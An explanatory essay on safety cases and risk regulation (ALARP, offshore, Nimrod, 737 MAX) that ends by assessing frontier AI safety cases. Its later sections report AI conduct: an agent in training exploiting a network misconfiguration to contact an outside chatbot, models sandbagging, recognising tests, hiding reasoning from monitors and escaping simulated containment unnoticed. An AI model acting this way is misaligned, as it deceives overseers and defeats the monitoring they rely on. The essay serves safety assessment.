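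Bloomfield and Rushby assess a finished case by whether its logic is valid, how probable its claims are, how well it has survived challenge, and how serious the residual risks are. They consider the available methods for calculating an overall probability fairly weak and mainly useful for deciding where to put more effort. They also point out that an argument from design can be stronger than one from probability. For example, showing that a civil reactor's core does not contain enough fissile material to explode like an atomic bomb is more convincing than calculating that such an explosion is unlikely.

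A simpler score counts how many defeaters, or doubts, the author has resolved, so four out of five is written 4|5. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that this score does not define how much confidence each resolved doubt should add. An author could also raise the score by inventing doubts that are easy to answer. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about such "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reason whenever someone dismisses a doubt.

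Few practitioners seem to use Assurance 2.0 to judge confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) cites a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two mentioned it. The method also depends on who reviews the case, because someone who had never worked in an emergency department might not have thought of the crowded night. If no one seriously challenges a safety case, it can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document used only to approve a decision already made.

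### What does "reasonably practicable" mean?

The triage case contains an argument that the tool meets a limit of 1 in 200, but no reason to accept that limit. The usual test in British safety law is whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The meaning of "reasonably practicable" comes largely from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a personal injury claim in which the Court of Appeal considered whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road.

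Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to prevent it, and can leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them. The test is deliberately biased towards safety, because a precaution may still be compulsory when the money, time and trouble somewhat outweigh the risk it prevents.

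HSE, Britain's main safety regulator, ignores a company's size and finances when applying this test. A start-up could not defend a more dangerous triage tool by saying it was short of money. In most everyday cases nobody does a calculation, because HSE expects companies to follow established good practice. Calculations matter more for new or complicated hazards.

ALARP alone could permit a very high risk if reducing it was expensive enough, so HSE also uses limits. They originated in the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose chairman, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk. Risktec, a safety consultancy, gives the usual figures for one person's risk of death per year:

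- A risk above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is unacceptable.
- Below that, a risk is tolerable only if it is ALARP.
- A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and regulators will not usually press for further reductions.

These figures are the regulator's policy, and most are not legal limits. According to Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because workers in high-risk groups already faced a risk close to that. The figure therefore partly reflects the risk that society already tolerated.

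### How much must a company spend to save a life?

Suppose 100 workers each face a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000. A new safety system would cut this to 1 in 100,000 and last 20 years. The expected number of deaths it would prevent is

(1/10,000 − 1/100,000) × 100 workers × 20 years = 0.18.

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the benefit is £360,000. With a disproportion factor of 3, the company should be prepared to spend up to about £1.08 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, gives a figure of £2,264,000 per fatal injury in 2025 prices, which raises the benefit to about £407,500 and the spending limit to about £1.22 million.

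Companies may also discount future benefits, giving them less weight than immediate ones. At HSE's suggested rate of 1.5% a year for safety benefits, the benefit falls to about £350,000 and the ceiling to £1.05 million. A system costing £900,000 would still be compulsory. The workers' remaining risk would be ten times the broadly acceptable level, so the company would also have to consider further measures.

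The factor of 3 is a rule of thumb. HSE has no formula for gross disproportion, but according to its cost-benefit guidance, nuclear inspectors start with a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. A company cannot rely on the calculation alone or use it to justify an intolerable risk.

The method is much less reliable for rare disasters. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 per year, and the plant will operate for 25 years. At 2003 values, eliminating the risk is worth £9,283, so even if that is multiplied by 10, the company need spend no more than about £93,000. But if the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the limit rises to £9.3 million. The limit depends on a probability that nobody can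 observe directly, and an AI developer would find it even harder to estimate the probability of a kind of accident that has never happened.

### Is ALARP too strict?

The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), which the British government commissioned, argues that ALARP has become a "ratchet" that requires ever lower risks for little benefit. One reactor designer added expensive air filters that reduced emissions by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. The Taskforce also questions the legal basis for gross disproportion. In a 2011 Supreme Court case, Lord Mance called the phrase "an unjustified gloss" on the statute's wording, though lawyers disagree about whether his comment binds other courts. The Taskforce wants the law to require proportionate measures instead.

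The filters are a poor argument against the test. If they cost so much for so little benefit, the designer could have relied on *Edwards* to refuse them. By the Taskforce's own account, companies often find it cheaper to add another safeguard than to argue with the regulator, and a new legal test would not necessarily change that. However, a lower standard could excuse companies from measures that cost two or three times their estimated benefit, and that benefit may be underestimated.

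In its response, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation, which it intends to finalise by the end of 2026. It also promises an expert panel on tolerable risk. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reported in September that some of the promised clarifications on risk were more than 90 days late. In *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026), two University of Sussex academics object that the wider reforms rest on assumption and play down safety risks.

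### Fixed limits and the "state of the art"

A legislator can instead set a numerical limit. British law, for example, limits the dose a member of the public may receive from work with radiation to 1 millisievert (mSv) a year. A fixed limit protects each person however much the protection costs. But a company has little reason to do better once it has met the limit, and if the limit covers rare failures, the company can only estimate whether it has met it.

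Numbers can also outlast the reasons for them. Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, has a much lower benchmark of 0.02 mSv, below which its inspectors need not press for improvements. It starts from a risk of death of 1 in a million and assumes that each sievert adds 5% to a person's risk of fatal cancer:

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 mSv.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 mSv a year, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The Taskforce found that companies and inspectors had come to treat the benchmark as a target. In July, ONR (2026) proposed raising the benchmark to 0.1 mSv and making clear that it is not a target for companies. On the same assumptions, a dose of 0.1 mSv corresponds to a risk of 5 in a million.

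A limit on each person's risk can also allow many deaths in total. A system that exposed a billion people to a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million each would kill 1,000 people a year on average. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks from everyday AI may become intolerable when repeated on a vast scale. HSE also gives extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once, because society objects more to one accident with ten deaths than to ten accidents with one death each.

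Other laws require companies to match the "state of the art", meaning roughly the best methods that specialists have established. The AI Act tells providers of high-risk systems to take the "generally acknowledged state of the art" into account. Applying such a standard doesn't require estimating the probability of disaster, and the standard becomes stricter as methods improve. It can also become stricter without good reason. The Taskforce describes inspectors who cited a lifting limit at Sizewell B as good practice for a reactor with a fundamentally different design. One proposed alternative needed a 230-metre structure, and the regulator eventually accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense.

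The more serious objection is that the best available method may not be good enough. HSE warns that even a practice used throughout an industry may not reduce risks enough. German nuclear law deals with this by requiring the precautions that science shows to be necessary. The Federal Constitutional Court held in *Kalkar* (1978) that the authorities must refuse the licence if those precautions are not yet technically possible. The AI Act also goes beyond the state of the art by requiring any remaining risk to be "acceptable". But it provides no test like gross disproportion, so the provider of the triage tool would have to justify its own limit of 1 in 200.

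## Do these regimes prevent accidents?

These regimes probably prevent accidents, but the evidence is thin. Disasters on the scale of Piper Alpha are so rare that a country can go decades without one even if its rules achieve little, and no one can observe what would have happened in the North Sea without safety cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) calls the evidence for the method's value "poor", although all three authors work on safety cases at the University of York. Anyone judging these regimes has to rely on offshore statistics, opinion surveys and official inquiries into failures.

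### The offshore record

Britain's offshore industry had two disasters that killed more than ten people on an installation between 1965, when it was just beginning, and 1992, when the first safety case regulations arrived. The Sea Gem drilling rig collapsed in 1965, killing 13, and Piper Alpha exploded in 1988. Steinzor (2011), in *Lessons from the North Sea*, acknowledges that nothing comparable had happened since, which supporters of safety cases count in their favour. But suppose the regulations had achieved nothing, and disasters had kept occurring at random at the old rate of two in 27 years. The chance of having none in the 19 years from 1992 to 2011 would still have been

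e^(−19 × 2/27) ≈ 0.24, or about one in four.

Oil and gas leaks are more useful evidence, because there are many of them and a large one that ignites can destroy a platform. Operators recorded 4,294 between 1992 and 2012, 192 of them major. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, analysed the leaks from 1995 to 2011, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and water depth. They found that the rate fell by 3.2% a year, or about 40% over the period, which they credit to the commitment of companies and the regulator under the safety case regime.

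The study cannot show that safety cases caused the fall. It has no data from before they were introduced (according to HSE, operating without an accepted one became illegal after November 1995) and no comparison with another country. When the researchers controlled for the oil price, which affects how much companies spend on maintenance, the estimated fall shrank to 0.8% a year and was no longer statistically significant.

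Their year-by-year estimates raise another doubt. Until 2004 the rate stayed within about 8% of its 1995 level, and by 2008 to 2010 it was about 40% lower. If writing the first safety cases had quickly made platforms safer, the rate should have fallen in the 1990s. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, with a huge margin of error, which suggests a problem with that year's data.

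The later fall may be due more to inspection. Risktec's *Deepwater aftermath* explains that HSE ran a programme aimed specifically at leaks from 2000 to 2004. After a 2005 change in the regulations reduced paperwork, HSE also moved many of its staff to inspection and verification. Safety cases could still have helped by giving inspectors something to check each platform against.

More recent figures have the same weakness. The law firm Pinsent Masons cites an industry report in which dangerous occurrences involving industrial processes fell by 22% in 2022, to the lowest number on record, but a raw count also falls when old fields close.

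Comparisons with the United States are no clearer. Steinzor reproduces drilling contractors' figures for 2007 to 2009, which work out to about 5.8 recorded injuries per million hours in American waters and 4.8 in European waters. Five workers died in American waters and one in European waters, but injuries that kept people off work were more common in Europe every year. The companies reported voluntarily, nobody audited the figures, and the European figures are not limited to Britain.

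Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The crew of the Deepwater Horizon, an American drilling rig, had gone seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work, and managers were on board to mark the achievement when the rig blew up.

People who work under the British regime mostly think it helps. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, quotes a 2003 review by the consultancy Vectra, which found "good support" for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically. The review found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. This is plausible evidence of how safety cases might work, but it is largely the opinion of people who had already invested in them.

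### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, summarised in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot air duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws behind this in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

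The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod aircraft, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a ministry team did the third. The Haddon-Cave review found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so the work became a box-ticking exercise. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the fire hazard from the duct was among them. According to the review, the company gave the ministry the misleading impression that it had finished the job properly, and the ministry team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable".

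Thirty years of flying showed that such fires were uncommon, but not that they were rare enough. The aircraft was also now older and flying more demanding missions. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss. He made this judgement in hindsight, but it is convincing because BAE Systems had already listed the hazard, as number H73.

### Deepwater Horizon: a regulator out of its depth

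On 20 April 2010 oil and gas surged up BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon. The blowout killed 11 workers and released about 4 million barrels of oil. Bob Graham, co-chair of the national commission that investigated, blamed the government as well as the industry, saying "Our regulators were consistently outmatched" (KUNC, *Oil Spill Commission Regulators Were Outmatched*, 2011).

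The regulator, the Minerals Management Service, relied largely on prescriptive rules. Shortly before the blowout, the crew tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back the oil and gas. They misread the result and concluded that the cement was holding. The commission found that federal rules did not require this test or explain how to carry it out. An inspector checking only what the rules required could have approved everything and missed the crew's most important decision that day.

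The agency also collected the government's income from drilling, which gave it what the commission called a "built-in incentive" to promote the industry, as quoted in Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*. *Here's the section from the National Commission report on the MMS failure* (2011) also blames industry, members of Congress and several administrations for resisting or failing to support tighter rules and more money for inspectors. The commission thought that even with both, the agency would have lacked people with the expertise to enforce the rules.

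The commission recommended strengthening prescriptive rules, including those on well design, and adding an assessment of each facility's own risks, similar to a North Sea safety case. Center for Progressive Reform's *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation* quotes this recommendation. The government later required offshore operators to have safety management systems, but did not make them wait for a regulator to accept a safety case.

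BP was one of the North Sea's biggest operators, which Steinzor considers awkward for supporters of the British system. If writing safety cases changes how a company thinks, BP should have brought that thinking to the Gulf of Mexico. Her objection undermines the larger claims about safety culture, but it doesn't rule out the more modest claim that BP was more careful where a regulator made it explain how its operations were safe.

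### Fukushima: a regulator too close to the industry

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and disabled most of its backup power. Three reactors melted down. By official count, more than 2,000 people in the prefecture later died from causes related to the disaster, many of them after evacuation.

An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The main regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the commission described how this affected decisions. In the early 1990s, officials discussed whether plants should prepare for a long loss of all electrical power. They left the rules unchanged and asked the power companies to draft reasons why such preparation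 was unnecessary.

The regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but it put off building defences and did not give the regulator this estimate until four days before the disaster. A more independent regulator might have demanded the calculation earlier and set a deadline for acting on it.

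Factors other than regulation also mattered. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and had the same regulator, but its owner had built it on much higher ground, and it shut down safely.

### The 737 MAX: a manufacturer checking its own assumptions

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The program relied on one sensor at a time, even though American rules require aircraft to be designed so that no single fault can cause a catastrophe.

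The design passed because Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. A false activation was not catastrophic on that assumption, so the rule against single faults did not apply. But in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. A committee of the House of Representatives found in 2020 that Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this test, but that the FAA had no record of hearing about it from them.

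Boeing later raised the limit on how far the program could move the aircraft's horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The House committee also obtained a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, in which 39% of respondents reported undue pressure.

Delegation alone does not explain the crashes, because the FAA has relied on manufacturers' staff for decades, and between February 2009 and January 2025 no crash of an American passenger airline killed more than one person. Delegation becomes dangerous when the regulator no longer knows enough to tell which assumptions it should check itself. In December 2020, Congress tightened the rules on delegation and on disclosing safety-critical information.

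### The argument over safety cases

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is the best-known critic of safety cases. Her main objection is that they encourage confirmation bias, because a company that has to argue that its system is safe will look for evidence of safety, as happened with the Nimrod. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

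*The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) examines the alternatives. In a mailing-list message titled *NYTimes* (2014), Leveson argued that a required process avoids the problem because the company follows it and does not choose what evidence to give the regulator. The 737 MAX casts doubt on this view. Boeing was working under detailed certification rules, yet its staff still had to judge how pilots would react, and they chose the convenient answer. Wilkinson, who helped develop the offshore regime at HSE, adds that prescriptive rules also rest on an untested claim that anyone who follows them will be safe.

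Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had "experienced much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support her claim. He is right that it needed evidence, but the official figures he cites begin only in the late 1990s, so they can't show that safety cases reduced accidents either. He accepts that there have been few rigorous studies.

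Supporters of safety cases have mostly responded by changing how people write them. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts that too many are biased, late or purely for show. In his method, as in Assurance 2.0, the safety case's author looks for reasons why the claims might be wrong. Hawkins requires this before the author adds each new level of detail. People independent of the author review the case, and the operator updates it as the system or its use changes. The method addresses Leveson's objection, but his worked example, an insulin pump, is not evidence that it prevents accidents.

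Haddon-Cave's position carries particular weight because he documented the worst known failure of a safety case. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites his review as finding that the use of safety cases was a major contributor to the Nimrod accident. He thought military safety cases had become dangerous because they gave people false confidence, but he recommended that the ministry keep the method. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, he noted that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

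Haddon-Cave (2017) told the nuclear industry in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that safety cases were "invaluable" when properly used. He wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that writers would start from the dangers and not from the conclusion. He said they should be short and easy to understand, and that the people who fly and maintain the aircraft should help write them. Outside consultants had often produced huge documents without visiting the aircraft. The engineers at the Nimrod's home base had played no part in its safety case, and few knew it existed.

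Steinzor, a law professor at the University of Maryland, objects instead that British offshore safety cases are confidential, unlike American pollution permits, which are public. Company officials and regulators can read the safety cases, and worker representatives can in limited circumstances, but academics, campaigners and journalists cannot. Outsiders therefore have no way to tell whether a safety case describes what happens on board. A consultant estimated that the document for a medium-sized platform runs to between 390 and 610 pages.

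Supporters have answered the objection about secrecy least well. Wilkinson's review of Leveson's paper relies on rigorous challenge by the regulator, but the public cannot independently judge how rigorous that challenge is. Habli and colleagues list the shortage of public examples among the obstacles to research, so secrecy also helps explain why the evidence is so limited.

British rules set an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on a worker's yearly risk of death, and the ALARP test still applies below it. Another of Steinzor's arguments, that the rules let companies stop at this limit, is therefore weaker.

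She also doubts that the United States could make safety cases work, because it had only 55 inspectors for about 3,500 offshore facilities in the Gulf. Wilkinson largely agrees that the regulator is important, and criticises Leveson for neglecting its role. He thinks the British and Australian regimes have depended on regulators who are better paid and have higher standing than their American counterparts. Steinzor would prefer the law to impose heavy liability and to require published compliance documents and the best available fail-safe equipment, which would help on any rig, although someone would still have to check that it worked.

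### What seems to make a regime work

Inquiries investigate disasters, so they cannot show how many regimes with the same faults happened to avoid one. Still, the cases suggest that some conditions matter more than the choice between safety cases and prescriptive rules.

A safety case regime depends partly on inspectors who understand the technology and do not depend on the industry's success. In 2007 HSE published the results of inspections at 100 British offshore installations, all of which needed an accepted safety case by law. Inspectors found the physical plant in "poor" condition at more than half of them. Ventilation systems meant to keep gas out of the crew's shelter failed to some degree in 64% of tests. Steinzor treats these results as proof that the regime was not working. They do show that a platform can decay despite having an accepted safety case, but competent inspectors found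 the decay and HSE published their findings. The American inspectors in the Gulf were less able to find such problems because many had little experience of deep-water drilling.

Someone also has to challenge the company's argument, and appointing an independent adviser does not ensure that this happens. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, approved BAE Systems' work without reading any of the reports. Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, heard similar evidence after a train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people in 1999. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

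Warnings have to reach people who can act on them. In November 2004 a hot air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave said should have been a "wake up call". In December 2009 a crew working for Transocean, the owner of the Deepwater Horizon, narrowly avoided a blowout in the North Sea after relying on a similar pressure test. The British regime had not prevented this near miss. The national commission found that Transocean had prepared a presentation on the lessons, but that the Deepwater Horizon's crew had never received it when their own well blew out four months after the near miss.

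Finally, a regulator needs the power to stop a system from operating and the willingness to use it. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The agency had the legal power to ground the fleet, but it reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came less than five months after the first. China grounded the aircraft the next day and most other countries soon followed, but the FAA waited until 13 March, three days after the crash.

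## Can anyone yet make a sound safety case for a general-purpose AI system?

Developers probably cannot yet make a sound safety case that a powerful general-purpose model will not cause a catastrophe. The safety case for an oil platform covers one installation doing one job, whereas a general-purpose model has no fixed job, its developer may replace it within months, and nobody can work out its behaviour from its design. Developers can make a much stronger case for a single product that uses such a model in one setting.

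### From a proposal to company policy

Two papers from 2024 developed the idea of writing safety cases for the most capable models. Clymer and colleagues (quoted by Feakins and colleagues) presented safety cases as a method that six British industries already used. Later that year, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out what a case for a frontier model should contain, including the objectives the model must meet to be safe enough and the scope within which the case holds. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies, and researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have drafted templates.

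In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear reactors, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

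In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's current safeguards from training to release. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before staff can use the model in their ordinary work and again before public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a news report on the document, OpenAI may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence does not meet its standard. But OpenAI sets that standard, and its own safety group and a board committee oversee the decisions.

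Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a safety case for a general-purpose model. Britain, where the method began, does not plan to require one either. AISI explains in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to "mandate requirements" for developers. It hopes instead to help them agree on good practice, which could later become formal standards.

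### Three ways to argue that a model is safe

Buhl and colleagues describe three main arguments. A developer can argue that the model is not capable of causing the harm, that safeguards would prevent it, or that the model would not use its capabilities to cause it.

The inability argument is the simplest. If a model cannot find a serious software flaw even with good tools and plenty of time, nobody needs to know whether it would attack a hospital's network. But the argument stops working as developers make models more capable, and OpenAI can no longer use it for cyberattacks. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, reports that the company's Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level for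 cybersecurity, so the company had to rely on safeguards to argue that the model was safe.

OpenAI uses four layers of protection: training the model to behave as intended, restricting what it can reach (containment), blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. During research, the company relies mainly on containment and monitoring. Once staff use the model in their daily work, it can reach the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so containment protects much less and the model's behaviour matters more. A safety argument that was adequate for the research stage is therefore not enough for internal use.

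Several layers of protection work well only if they don't tend to fail together. Suppose containment fails on one day in 1,000, and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, a model escapes unnoticed on one day in 100,000. But a model clever enough to find a hole in the containment may also be good at hiding what it does next. If the monitor misses one in five of those escapes, a model escapes unnoticed on one day in 5,000. The two generators that share a fuel tank have the same problem, but here the shared cause of failure is the model's skill, which grows with each new generation of models.

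An incident on 20 September 2026 shows both the value and the limits of layered safeguards. 日本時事新聞 reports that an agent in training exploited a misconfigured part of OpenAI's network to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now stops a job automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet, and a central control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

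The third argument, that a model will behave well even though it could do harm, would be the most useful for very capable systems, but it is also the hardest to support. OpenAI accepts that, given the current state of research, developers cannot rely on a model's training alone to prevent harm.

### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, claiming that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and enough situational awareness to understand its circumstances, such as how people are overseeing it. DeepMind tested for both and argued that the model lacked the abilities it would need.

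*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the case by six outsiders, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately, then examined its scope and logic, worked out their own list of ways the model might do harm, weighed the test results, and wrote three opposing cases. To counter the bias of authors who want their case to succeed, they set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson.

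The reviewers' most important objection is to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. They point to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, someone with privileged access made a change without trying to hide it, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

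These examples weaken the premise but don't refute the whole case. Knight Capital's loss was below $1 billion, the amount the reviewers themselves used as one mark of severe harm, and both events were accidents. They show that human oversight can miss a dangerous change, but not that Gemini 2.5 Pro could have made one on purpose without being caught.

The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the narrow claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked them in real use. DeepMind had not ruled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. Two reviewers also tried weighing the results by their likelihoods, as recommended by Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped to invent. They found that the exercise clarified their thinking, but that the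 numbers were too subjective to use directly and the tests overlapped too much to count as separate evidence.

The reviewers could not check many parts of the published case, which did not define severe harm or make clear whether it covered only the model or also the tools and memory that staff might attach to it. "Internal deployment" could have meant use in one laboratory or across all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. They saw no hazard analysis, no detailed account of the human oversight that the argument relied on, and no statement of how confident DeepMind was in its conclusion. They also could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research.

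The six reviewers judged DeepMind's argument as the basis for a decision to deploy, which is a harsh standard if it was research. They praise it as unusually explicit and attribute its gaps more to the state of the field than to DeepMind. Still, working part-time and with little help from the company, they found reasons to seriously doubt a central premise, which they could do only because DeepMind had published the argument.

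### How much can clean tests prove?

Even a perfect test record supports only a limited claim. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of tasks. The chance that it passes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean trials, then, the failure rate could still be as high as 3%. The true rate may be much lower, but the trials do not show it. The number of trials needed rises quickly as the target becomes stricter:

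| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Failures per day at that rate, if the model does 10 million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 1 |

A tester who sees no failures needs about 30,000 trials to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. A single failure raises that number to about 47,000.

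Developers can run many trials quickly if each is a short question, but agents take longer to test. If each trial takes five hours and the developer runs 1,000 copies at once, 30,000 trials take about six days, but 30 million take 17 years, by which time the model would be long obsolete.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. A developer may learn little more from 30,000 small variations on 30 scenarios than from 30 trials, and after 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 10%. Barrett and colleagues similarly criticized DeepMind's stealth tests, which were less independent than one would assume from their number.

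Real use differs from testing in ways that the developer does not control. Customers find new purposes for a model and connect it to tools that did not exist when the developer tested it. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately, not at random. Even if only one request in 10 million defeats a model's safeguards, an attacker who finds it can use it every time.

Updates cause a further problem, because a developer who retrains a model can't assume that the new version has the same failure rate as the one it tested. The provider of the hospital's triage tool could test each update on a few thousand patients against fixed limits. But a developer that wants to exclude a failure rate of 1 in 10 million would have to run another 30 million trials without a failure, or justify relying on the old ones.

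A model that recognises tests undermines the method more seriously. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Then only 3,000 of 30,000 clean trials show how it behaves when it takes the task to be real. The upper limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, but the testers would not know this because they can't tell which trials the model recognised.

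### Can monitoring make up for the limits of testing?

If tests before release cannot rule out rare failures, a developer can monitor the model in use and intervene. How well this works depends on the model's "monitorability". AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines this as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly use a second AI model to review the first one's actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability a "core pillar" of OpenAI's safety cases.

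That pillar is getting weaker. AISI tests advanced models before their release, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are declining, some faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site ifeng describes the results in more detail in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

Models can increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning. The model best at this solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student well over half an hour, while no earlier model had solved problems that would take more than a few minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning reveals nothing if the model doesn't need to write any.

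Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were poor at this, and described the weakness as reassuring. By December AISI had found that recent models could leave specified content out of their reasoning more reliably than earlier ones, although they still struggled when the reasoning was tens of thousands of words long. The researchers had told the models to leave the content out, so the result does not show how often a model would hide something without being told to.

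AISI also told models to escape from simulated closed environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest environment, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped unnoticed in nearly half of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The comparison excludes the many runs in which Mythos refused to try, and the monitor caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. A monitor that also read the model's reasoning might have done better, but the other two trends make that approach less dependable.

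Wang and colleagues expect the decline in monitorability to continue. They found that models with better basic training tend to reason better without writing their reasoning down, and that reinforcement learning can improve models' control over what they write. The researchers acknowledge that these abilities are imperfect measures of monitorability, but both improvements come from the ordinary work of making models more capable. AISI still considers monitoring useful and sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs to state how often the monitor catches the specific model misbehaving, and what result would make the case invalid. Barrett and colleagues asked for a similar condition in DeepMind's safety case.

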